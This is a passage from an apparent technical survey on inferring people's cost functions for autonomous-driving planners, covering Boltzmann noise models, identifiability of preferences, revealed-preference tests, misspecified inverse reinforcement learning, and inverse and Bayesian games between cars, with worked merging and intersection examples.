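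The payoffs also leave out the effort of thinking. The players received $2 for taking part, plus the result of one randomly chosen game at a cent a point. Finding an option worth 10 more points therefore raised a player's expected earnings by half a cent. At the study's basic rate of $12 an hour, a player earned that much in 1.5 seconds. A player who chose quickly and sometimes wrongly might have been making good use of their time. With larger stakes the same person might think for longer, so a β estimated from small stakes should not carry over to a decision in which a mistake means a crash.

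Strouse and colleagues' participants had more reason to care about the score, since the average bonus was larger than the $4 base payment. But they may also have been playing for fun. One wrote afterwards, "Oh man I never laughed so much in my life."

Carroll and colleagues had a more serious problem, because many of their participants did not try to cook well. They spent the game watching the agent or getting in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. The researchers excluded these games and some incomplete ones from their main results. When they put the uncooperative games back, the agent trained with imitated humans still led the agent trained by self-play, but the difference was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). A person who blocks a robot to see what happens may be pursuing that goal very effectively, and developers of delivery robots or driverless cars can expect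 some people to do this.

A preference can also spoil cooperation without any ill will. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method added onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixed soup worth no points. Its training partners had differed in skill and convention, but they had all been trained to maximize the same score. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method might produce poor partners if the reward did not match how people approached the task.

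### Back to an intersection

The same models can be applied to traffic, but the researcher again has to supply the payoffs. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 models on drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The recordings covered 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points.

For every second of a left or right turn, their software set up a game between the turning driver and the drivers whose paths crossed that driver's. As in the two-layer planner of Fisac and colleagues, each driver first chose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory to carry it out. Utility depended on progress, distance from other vehicles and giving way to pedestrians.

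The models came from three families. In the first, drivers ignored what others wanted and judged each manoeuvre by either its best or its worst outcome. In the second, some drivers did this and others responded to them, as in level-1 reasoning. In the third, drivers aimed for a Nash equilibrium but sometimes chose something else, and they were less likely to make errors that reduced their payoff more. Unlike players in a quantal response equilibrium, these drivers did not allow for others' errors. In all three families, the amount of noise could vary with the traffic situation.

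The third family generally fitted the recordings best, and most of its models also predicted manoeuvres best in held-out data. This result depended on how many of the other drivers' possible trajectories the model considered. The best-fitting versions included a typical trajectory for each manoeuvre and the most extreme ones that the vehicle could follow. With only the typical trajectory, equilibrium with errors made the worst predictions of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore advise using one of the simpler families when a planner lacks the computing power to consider more trajectories.

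This does not necessarily conflict with the laboratory games, where Nash equilibrium did badly, because the traffic model includes noise, and the equilibrium model with noise did about as well as level-2 reasoning in the laboratory. Unlike the players, drivers also have traffic lights and priority rules that show who should go first. Most drivers have made thousands of turns, while each player saw a game once and received no feedback.

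The researchers' error measure may also favour equilibrium. If a game had several equilibria, they compared the driver's action with whichever one made the error smallest. In the merging game, yielding and holding speed each belong to an equilibrium, so neither would ever count as an error. A model that accepts every action can fit past data very well and still be of little use for predicting what will happen next. The predictions on new data are a better test because the model has to divide its probability among all the possible manoeuvres.

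The payoffs are harder to check. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights by hand, at 0.25 for distance from other vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.25 for progress. Suppose that, with no pedestrian nearby, turning scores 0.8 for progress and 0.1 for distance, while waiting scores 0.2 for progress and 0.9 for distance. Under their weights, the total payoff for waiting is 0.05 higher. A driver who weighted progress at 0.35 and distance at 0.15 would be right to turn. If waiting were the only equilibrium manoeuvre, the model with the highest estimated precision (190.8, on a scale that works like β) would give that turn a probability of about 1 in 14,000.

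All 25 models used the same weights, which made the comparison fair, but a different model might have done best with other weights. Sarkar and Czarnecki could test this by repeating the comparison with several sets of weights. Estimating the weights from the recordings would be harder, because a driver who cares little about distance and a driver who often misjudges it can make the same turn.

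## What behaviour can reveal about a cost function

Estimating a cost function requires an assumption about how people turn costs into actions. Without one, the same behaviour can support opposite conclusions about what a driver wants.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose a driver in the merging game has always yielded when the robot merged and held speed when it waited. Let C be the driver's costs in the original table, and −C the same costs with every sign reversed. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

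| Explanation | The driver's costs | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | C | picks the cheapest option |
| Anti-optimiser | −C | picks the most expensive option |
| Rule-follower | 0 for everything | yields to a merging car, otherwise holds speed |

The anti-optimiser yields to a merging car because yielding then costs −2 and holding speed costs −10, and −2 is the higher number.

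All three explanations give the same forecast for every merge, so a car that only has to predict whether the driver will yield can use any of them. A courteous car, which also counts the driver's inconvenience, needs the right explanation, because merging leaves the optimiser worse off by 2, the anti-optimiser better off by 2, and the rule-follower unaffected.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a decision procedure p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit, because p could ignore R and always produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations therefore can't solve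 the problem.

A machine that tries to serve such a person could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, for any policy the machine adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

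1. Any pair of p and R that fits also generates the behaviour, by applying p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into a rule-follower with no preferences. A few others turn it into an optimiser who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, or into an anti-optimiser with the opposite reward.
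3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the sign of R and making p treat every reward as its opposite also takes very little code. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to quantify that effect for each person and product. It would also have to identify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that.

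This last argument is weaker than the four steps, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. A sensible explanation can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals and a flawed method of pursuing them, a program that describes both might be shorter than any alternative. Even then, it would be only a few symbols shorter than the absurd pairs built from it, including its opposite, and so small a difference is a poor basis for deciding whether somebody wants to avoid a crash.

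Another objection is that the same argument would make physics impossible, since a physicist could also put two cancelling minus signs into a law of nature. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, replies that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable once a machine acts on them, as the courteous car shows.

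Evidence from inside the agent might help identify its cost function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She calls in either case, but a program for the first Alice would calculate odds from the cards, while a program for the second would assess Bob's behaviour. If Alice were human, researchers would first have to work out which brain activity corresponds to which calculation.

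Otherwise the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The planners in earlier sections already make one by requiring β to be positive, which rules out the anti-optimiser. This requirement is reasonable, but the observer can't infer it from the data, because reversing the signs of both β and the cost function in the Boltzmann model leaves every probability unchanged.

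### Whether any cost function fits

Economists have studied the more modest question of whether a person's choices are consistent with optimising anything at all. According to *GARP for Kids*, Paul Samuelson began this work in 1938 by showing how to think about rational choice using only observable data. Economists usually speak of maximising utility instead of minimising cost.

The test compares what a shopper bought with what they could have bought. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a shopper directly reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y by choosing x when y was affordable. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between these choices. If a chain of such choices ranks x at least as high as y, the shopper must never buy y when x would have cost less.

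The following shopper violates it.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | 5 | 4 |

The shopper bought one bundle in week 1, when a second bundle was cheaper, and bought the second in week 2, when the first was cheaper. No stable utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases.

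Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, shows that such contradictions are the only obstacle. In the version given by *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), three statements are equivalent:

- The data satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function explains the data, and for every bundle there is a slightly different one that the shopper would like better.
- Some utility function explains the data that is continuous, always rises with more goods, and is concave, so that mixtures are at least as good as extremes.

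The test must require that the shopper could always be better off. Otherwise, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would make all purchases optimal, and the test could never fail. That function describes another agent with no preferences. The test could also never fail if utility could change freely from week to week.

Few real records are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how close they come. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction by which the analyst can multiply the budgets and leave no contradictions. The shopper above scores 0.8, because with budgets of 4 instead of 5 neither purchase reveals a strict preference.

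Echenique, Lee and Shum, who studied supermarket purchases, note that the test has little power when spending varies a lot compared with prices. If the shopper had spent 50 in week 2, nothing they could have bought that week would have been affordable in week 1, so they would have passed whatever they chose. Recordings of drivers who never face a difficult trade-off are uninformative for a similar reason.

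### Whether one in the chosen class fits

A shopper can also pass the test without fitting the researcher's model. Suppose coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. The shopper buys 3 coffees and 1 tea in week 1, then 1 coffee and 3 teas in week 2. Each week's purchase costs 5, and the other week's purchase would have cost 7 at the same prices, so the two choices don't contradict each other.

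Suppose the researcher allows only utility functions of the form a × coffee + b × tea. Buying some of each is then optimal at week 1 prices only if b is twice a, and at week 2 prices only if a is twice b. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, although by Afriat's theorem a utility function of some other form fits the purchases.

If the researcher adds Boltzmann noise and fits the weights, coffee and tea come out equally valuable and the shopper looks rather careless. But the shopper may be a perfect optimiser who likes variety, which the class of cost functions leaves out. The motorway driver models had the same weakness. A large noise estimate therefore can't show that a person optimises badly unless the researcher has other reasons to trust the class.

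### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Even with the right class, the assumed link between costs and behaviour will be wrong to some degree. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors are harmless. Let f be the assumed model, which maps each reward function to the behaviour it should produce, and let g be the true one. A person with reward R\* behaves according to g(R\*). With unlimited data, the software infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*).

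They call f robust to g if every such R is equivalent to the true reward. In symbols, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

The definition also requires that f gives an equivalent reward when f is correct, that f and g differ, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

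| How the true behaviour differs from the model | Same optimal policies guaranteed | Same ranking guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Different β, but the same in all situations | yes | yes |
| Other mistakes, with the best actions always the most likely | yes | no |
| The best actions not always the most likely | no | no |
| Different discount factor or different beliefs about how the environment works | no | no |

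A model that assumes perfect optimising tolerates none of these errors.

In the table's first row, a wrong β only rescales the costs. If the software assumes a β of 1 for a driver whose true β is 0.5, it infers cost differences half their true size but still predicts the same choices. The scale affects a courteous car, however, which would then merge at any courtesy weight λ below 4 instead of below 2.

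The second row covers people whose β depends on the situation, as it did in the laboratory games. Suppose a driver's cost of failing to yield is 6 in simple merges and 8 in complicated ones, and their β is 0.5 in simple merges and 0.2 in complicated ones. Software that assumes β is always 0.5 will estimate the costs as 6 and 3.2. These estimates correctly imply that yielding is better in both kinds of merge, but wrongly imply that failing to yield is worse for the driver in simple merges than in complicated ones.

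Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by the discount factor. Suppose that changing lanes costs a driver 1 now and saves 5 three steps later, and the driver's discount factor is 0.5. The saving is worth only 0.625 to the driver now, so they usually stay in their lane. Software that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers from the same behaviour that the saving is about 0.86 instead of 5. On a road where the saving arrives after one step, the driver values it at 2.5 and usually changes lanes, but the software calculates a value of 0.77 and predicts that they will stay.

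An agent's wrong model of the environment has similar effects. If a driver wrongly believes that a gap is about to close, software that assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate will infer the wrong costs from their caution.

These theorems are strict, so a "no" means that inference goes wrong for some reward functions, possibly only slightly. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar ranking of policies, but they did not measure how similar.

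### How large the errors become

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how large the errors in an inferred reward can be when the assumed model of the human is wrong. In the worst case, for any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the estimate. The squared error in the reward parameters θ can exceed half of its largest possible value. The researchers constructed such a person by altering the probabilities of exactly the actions in the record, and a real person's behaviour is unlikely to differ from the model in that way by chance.

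They then proved a more encouraging result for smoother behaviour:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The number c is larger when the probabilities of actions determine the reward more precisely. The result assumes, roughly, that as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption is false.

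The bound can also be too loose to be useful. When the assumed discount factor is wrong, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the assumed and true factors divided by (1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor). This formula gives 0.44 for confusing 0.50 with 0.59, but 90 for confusing 0.90 with 0.99. The bound is therefore about 200 times looser for the more far-sighted people, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

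The experiments mostly supported the encouraging result. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a larger, more distant one, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the estimated reward grew as the person differed more from the model, without sudden jumps. Simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, gave similar results.

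Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained software to imitate the group, mixed it with a near-optimal player in varying proportions, and used each mixture as the assumed model of how people play. The larger the imitation's share of the mixture, the more accurately they could infer where the player was trying to land.

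The test was favourable because each mixture moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain. A researcher improving a model of drivers may correct one bias and miss another. The software also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a driver model may have many weights that can compensate for one another.

Strong biases can distort the estimates more. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, the estimates were far worse when the software wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew the person's biases. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so they walked to a small reward nearby instead of a larger one out of sight. Software that assumed Boltzmann rationality could fit this behaviour only by estimating the two rewards as nearly equal.

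### Three repairs and what they require

One fix is to learn the link between rewards and behaviour from tasks in which the researcher already knows the reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to condense recorded behaviour into a description of the task, and another to predict the reward in any state from that description. The behaviour can be clumsy, or consist of gestures that only indicate a goal. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. Under standard assumptions, its estimate approaches the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

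The known rewards supply the information that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, behaviour alone can't provide. But somebody has to collect them, and people must behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in the training data. Researchers could pay drivers in a simulator to follow a known reward, but drivers on a real road have more to lose and may choose differently. The reward labels would also be wrong if the participants wanted something other than the payment.

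Another repair allows for people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, which may start badly but whose average excess loss over the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which action is best for this learner by predicting that it will repeat its last action. The observer can't reliably learn how much worse the other actions are, because a learner that loses 3 by choosing wrongly and one that loses 30 may both end up always choosing correctly.

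The other kind of learner keeps making Boltzmann mistakes even as its estimates of the rewards become accurate. If the observer knows β and fixes the total of the rewards, it can work out the size of each reward from how often the learner takes each action. This works because the learner makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. To use either result, a researcher has to know which kind of learner they are watching, and nobody has shown that drivers fit either description.

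Researchers can also estimate beliefs together with preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer what people want from sequences of choices. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The economists' models also explain apparent randomness differently. A person may optimise perfectly but seem random because they respond to something the researcher can't see.

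Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because they affect choices jointly. Suppose a driver turns down a gap that would save them 5 units of cost. They may think there is a 10% chance of a crash that would cost 50, or a 1% chance of one that would cost 500. Either way the expected loss is 5, and the choice is the same. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs separate evidence about what the driver believes, for instance from asking them or from situations in which the risk is obvious. The researcher could instead assume that the driver's beliefs are correct, but might then mistake ignorance for noise or an unusual preference.

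### When the planner changes its own behaviour

Designers estimate cost functions partly to predict reactions to things that have never happened. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long, with so little change, that past data could not directly show what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate choices under different taxes. A robot car with a new planner needs the same kind of prediction, because drivers have only reacted to the old planner.

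From the driver's point of view, the robot is part of the environment. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned with any of the standard models of a person may no longer have the right optimal policies once the environment responds differently to the person's actions, even if the model is correct and the data are unlimited. Only a change in the starting situation is always harmless.

Suppose that a robot has always backed off when a driver held speed. Yielding costs the driver 2 and holding costs 0, so the driver holds. Because the recordings contain no near misses, we can't tell from them whether a near miss would cost this driver 10 or 1. Both values fit every recorded choice equally well, with or without Boltzmann noise.

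The designers then install a planner that continues to merge in 30% of the cases where the driver holds speed. Once the driver knows this, holding speed has an expected cost of 3 if a near miss costs 10, and the driver should yield. If a near miss costs 1, the expected cost is 0.3, and the driver should keep holding speed. Cost functions that fitted the old recordings perfectly could therefore predict opposite reactions to the new planner.

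The first encounters with the new planner may be misleading too. A driver who dislikes near misses will keep holding their speed until they discover that the robot no longer backs off. If the software assumes that the driver already knows this, it will infer that near misses don't bother them.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes, in its review of earlier work, that data from different environments can narrow the range of possible cost functions. For a robot car, this could mean testing several planners that back off to different degrees, at some risk to the drivers who meet the assertive ones. Designers could instead estimate the cost of a near miss from encounters between human drivers, who don't always back off, but this assumes that people mind a near miss with a robot as much as one with another person.

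## Drivers who misjudge each other's aims

A driver with the wrong information can choose rationally and still do the wrong thing. A planner that assumes drivers have the same information it has will attribute their errors to carelessness instead of ignorance, and so make the wrong allowance for them.

### How ignorance passes for noise

Suppose a driver in the merging game always picks the best option but fails to notice the robot one time in ten, and so yields to 90% of merges. A planner that fits the Boltzmann model to this record will estimate β at ln(9)/8, or about 0.27. The mistake does no harm at first, because the robot still waits, as it should.

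The robot then meets a motorcyclist, who has more to lose from a near miss. The rider's penalty for holding speed when the robot merges is 20 instead of 10. Everything else stays the same, including the one-in-ten chance that the rider doesn't notice the robot.

| | Holding costs 10 | Holding costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of yielding | 90% | 90% |
| Probability in the fitted Boltzmann model | 90% | 99.3% |
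| True average cost of merging | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Average cost the planner expects | 5.9 | 1.3 |

The Boltzmann model assumes that people make a mistake less often when its consequences are worse, so the planner expects the motorcyclist to yield almost every time. But a rider who hasn't seen the robot doesn't know there is any reason to yield. So the robot merges, at an average cost of 5.9, although waiting would have had a cost of only 5.

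A planner can allow for both problems at once:

P(yield) = (1 − m) / (1 + exp(−βD))

Let m be the probability that the driver misses the robot, and D be how much worse it is for the driver to hold speed than to yield. Data from a single value of D can't separate m from β. The 90% record fits a perfect optimiser who misses the robot 10% of the time, a noisy driver who never misses it, and a driver with m at 5% and β at 0.36. Varying D would help, since in 100 merges in front of motorcyclists, noise alone would produce about one failure to yield and inattention alone would produce ten. Sounding the horn would be a safer test, because it should alert drivers who haven't noticed the robot but have little effect on those who choose carelessly.

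### What an inverse game takes for granted

Drivers who do see the robot can still be wrong about what it wants. Inverse games usually rule this out by assuming that only the observer is ignorant of the agents' costs. Let y be the observed movements, x the true positions and speeds, u the agents' controls, and Γ(θ₁, …, θ_N) the game in which agent i has cost parameters θᵢ. An inverse game solves

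maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u, where (x, u) is an equilibrium of Γ(θ₁, …, θ_N)

Peters's doctoral dissertation, *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), develops methods of this kind that also estimate the agents' current states and future decisions. The equilibrium condition assumes that the agents know one another's true costs, since each agent must respond correctly to them.

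For some tasks this is nearly true. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aerial GRIPPER*, built a drone that catches a target trying to escape. The software infers how the target weighs saving energy, keeping to its path and escaping, and it updates its plan more than 50 times a second. It assumes a Nash equilibrium, and a target in a chase can easily guess that the drone is trying to catch it. A driver has much less evidence about whether the driver alongside wants to change lanes.

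### Two cars that misread each other

Suppose the robot and the driver have the costs in the original merging table, but each is wrong about the other's costs. The robot thinks the driver is the stubborn type, for whom yielding costs 12. The driver thinks the robot is in such a hurry that waiting would cost it 60. The robot expects the driver to hold speed whatever happens, so it waits. The driver expects the robot to merge whatever happens, so the driver yields. The gap goes unused, although both chose correctly given what they believed.

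An observer using an ordinary inverse game has to explain this with costs that both sides know. The robot waits beside an open gap, so the observer infers that it prefers its own lane. The driver slows for a car that isn't coming, which the observer takes as a preference for driving slowly. These costs fit the encounter perfectly but predict badly. If the driver turned off the road, the observer would expect the robot to stay in its lane, when in fact it would merge at once.

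Khan and colleagues describe a similar deadlock between two cars side by side. One driver wants to move into the other's lane, and the other intends to stay in it. Each misjudges the other's target lane, both drive too cautiously, and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that they understand each other may conclude that both want to stay in their current lanes.

Their alternative, a level-2 inverse game, also estimates what each agent believes about the others. (The name has nothing to do with the level-2 players of level-k reasoning.) Write θᵢⱼ for agent i's estimate of agent j's cost parameters, and θᵢᵢ for its own parameters, which it knows. Each agent solves the game Γ(θᵢ₁, …, θᵢ_N) as if everybody agreed on those numbers, then carries out its own part of the solution, uᵢᵢ. The observer solves

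maximise p(y | x, u) over all θᵢⱼ, where u = (u₁₁, …, u_NN) and each uᵢᵢ comes from an equilibrium of Γ(θᵢ₁, …, θᵢ_N)

For two cars, the model now has four sets of parameters instead of two, and for ten cars it has a hundred. The ordinary inverse game is the special case in which all agents hold the same estimates, so the best level-2 explanation always fits the data at least as well as the best ordinary one. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that drivers misjudge each other. Predicting later movements would be a stronger test.

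### How far off the ordinary inference can be

Khan and colleagues derived bounds on the error for linear-quadratic games, in which the agents' movements follow linear equations and their costs are quadratic. The equilibrium then solves a set of linear equations, Mz + Sx₀ = 0, where x₀ is the starting position, z lists the movements and some auxiliary variables, and the matrix M depends on the costs. Let Mᵢ be the matrix for the game that agent i thinks it is playing, zᵢ the solution it computes, and M\* the matrix for everyone's true costs. The smallest squared error that an ordinary inverse game can reach, L₁, satisfies

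L₁ ≤ ½ Σᵢ [σ_max(Mᵢ − M\*) / σ_min(M\*) × ‖zᵢ‖]²

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The numerator is large when agent i is badly wrong about the game, and the denominator is small when the equilibrium is sensitive to such mistakes. If every agent is right about the game, the bound is zero.

There is also a lower bound:

L₁ ≥ ½ Σᵢ [‖Eᵢ(Mᵢ − M̄)z‖ / σ_max(M̄)]²

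M̄ is the harmonic mean of the agents' matrices (the inverse of the average of their inverses), and Eᵢ picks out agent i's own controls. Khan and colleagues interpret this result as a minimum error that depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ.

The lower bound is less secure than the upper one. The proof finds the best shared explanation by averaging the agents' whole solutions, including their predictions about each other. But L₁ compares only what each agent did, so an observer doesn't have to match those predictions, and a wrong explanation may fit the agents' actions perfectly.

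Two drivers travel near each other at speeds v₁ and v₂. Each wants to drive at a desired speed, d₁ or d₂, but also to match the other's speed. Driver 1's cost is therefore (v₁ − d₁)² + (v₁ − v₂)², and driver 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. At the equilibrium, v₁ = (2d₁ + d₂)/3, and v₂ again follows by swapping the subscripts. If both want to go 30 metres per second but each thinks the other wants 24, both will drive at 28. An ordinary inverse game fits these speeds exactly with a desired speed of 28 for both drivers. The error in that estimate appears only when one of them has the road to themselves and speeds up to 30.

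Level-2 inference can't resolve this ambiguity either. A driver at 28 may want 30 and think the other driver wants 24, or want 27 and think the other driver wants 30. To tell which, the observer needs to see the driver in other situations or already know something about the driver's beliefs.

In Khan and colleagues' own simulations of linear-quadratic games, wrong beliefs did affect the fit. The ordinary method fitted much worse as the agents' beliefs moved apart, while the level-2 method could handle larger differences.

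The level-2 search is difficult partly because its loss function isn't convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so software that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. Khan and colleagues give two sets of parameters with losses of 0.0612 and 0.6025. If the function were convex, the loss halfway between them would be at most their average, 0.3319, but it is 0.4041. The two sets differ only in one agent's own cost function, and both contain the correct beliefs, so the problem arises even when the software doesn't have to search over beliefs. The software may therefore settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

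### Sixty-four lane changes

Khan and colleagues then ran 64 simulations of two cars on a two-lane road 4 metres wide. Both cars aimed for the centre of the same lane, 1 metre from the road's edge. The researchers varied where each car thought the other was heading, from 0.5 to 4 metres across the road. When both beliefs were right, the lane change succeeded. It often still succeeded with moderate errors, sometimes through aggressive manoeuvres. With somewhat larger errors, the cars got stuck and then recovered, and the largest errors often left them deadlocked.

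When applied to one of the runs that began with a deadlock, both kinds of inference at first wrongly placed the cars' targets near the middle of the road, but eventually found the true ones. The ordinary method's mistake was therefore temporary, though a planner has to act during those first seconds.

Only the level-2 method could identify why the cars had got stuck. At first it wrongly estimated that each car thought the other was heading for the middle of the road, perhaps partly because the software had started every estimate there. Once the second car began to change lanes, the estimate of its belief quickly became correct. The estimate of the first car's belief never became fully correct, although it did correctly show that this car thought the second preferred the other lane. After the cars had separated, the first car would have driven the same way whatever it thought of the second,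 so its movements no longer carried any information about that belief.

The simulated cars followed the same model that the software used to interpret them, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover beliefs of this form. Real drivers may not have such beliefs. The cars also moved slowly, with a desired speed of 2 metres per second. More importantly, they kept their wrong beliefs for the whole 15 seconds. A person who had waited several seconds for a neighbour to change lanes would probably start to doubt that it would.

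### Players who know what they don't know

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games between players who know that they lack information. Each player has a private type, such as stubborn or obliging, and everyone knows how common each type is. A strategy specifies what each type would do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type minimises its average cost over the types it might be facing:

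sᵢ(θᵢ) = argmin over a of Σ P(θⱼ | θᵢ) Cᵢ(a, sⱼ(θⱼ); θᵢ)

Suppose the robot and the other driver in the merging game act simultaneously, and 10% of drivers are stubborn, meaning they always hold speed. At most 90% of drivers will yield, but merging is worthwhile for the robot only if more than 91.8% do, so it waits. Obliging drivers can work this out, so they hold speed too. The stubborn drivers thus remove the equilibrium in which the robot merges, even though nobody has made a mistake and everyone's beliefs are accurate.

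Harsanyi's players are unsure of each other's aims but know the correct odds, whereas the cars in Khan and colleagues' work plan on mistaken beliefs that they treat as certain. Khan and colleagues' case is a hypergame, in which the players are playing different games without realising it. Kulkarni and Fu (2019), in *Opportunistic Synthesis in Reactive Games under Information Asymmetry*, call this a first-level hypergame. In a second-level hypergame, one player knows about the misunderstanding. Kulkarni and Fu study a robot with a two-part task whose opponent knows about only one part. From some positions, the robot may be able to finish a task that a fully informed opponent would have blocked. But if the opponent can already block the part it knows about, its ignorance of the other part doesn't help the robot.

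Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, apply the idea to a human driver among automated cars. The driver can tell whether a car's style is, say, aggressive or conservative, but doesn't know its exact cost function, so they assume the average weights for that style. The automated cars know the driver does this. Let ε be the largest difference between a car's true weights and the average for its style. If the cars have learned the driver's cost function correctly, the driver could gain at most Lε by switching plans, where L is a positive constant. A driver who doesn't notice gains that small will have no reason to switch.

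The theorem doesn't give L a numerical value, but the example of the two speeds suggests why small misjudgements might be harmless. If each driver underestimates the other's desired speed by e, each ends up worse off by e²/18, which is 2 units for an error of 6 metres per second and about 0.06 for an error of 1. This doesn't hold in the merging game, because its choices are all-or-nothing and a small change in belief can switch the robot from waiting to merging.

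### A distribution instead of a best guess

A planner can also account for uncertainty about other drivers' aims. The inverse games above return a single best-fitting set of aims, even when many others fit the data equally well. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, trained a neural network containing a game solver to sample possible aims in proportion to their probability. It draws 1,000 samples in about 7 milliseconds.

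They tested it in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where an oncoming car was equally likely to go straight or turn left across the robot's path. The table covers the encounters in which the oncoming car turned left. A run counts as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's goal.

| How the robot car chose | Collisions when the other car arrived first | Collisions when the robot arrived first |
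|---|---|---|
| Planned for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Planned for the most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Planned for the goal that best fitted the movements | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Drew a goal from past experience without watching the car | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Choosing the goal that best fit the other car's movements was hardly safer than not watching the car at all. Until the car begins to turn, both goals explain its movements equally well, so the choice is largely arbitrary. Most of the improvement seems to have come from knowing in advance that left turns were common, since even the planner that used only the most probable goal rarely collided. The network had learned this from simulated encounters with the same even mix of left turns and straight crossings, so its predictions could be less reliable at an intersection with a different mix.

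On a simulated single-lane road, the same method estimated how fast the driver of the rear car wanted to go. The estimate was precise when the car in front was faster. When a slower car blocked the way, the method returned roughly the distribution it had started with, because watching the blocked car could not narrow the estimate further.

Camera images can fill some of these gaps. In another version of the intersection test, the colour of the oncoming car showed which way it would go, in place of a turn signal. With the images, the collision rate in the most dangerous encounters fell from 1.57% to zero.

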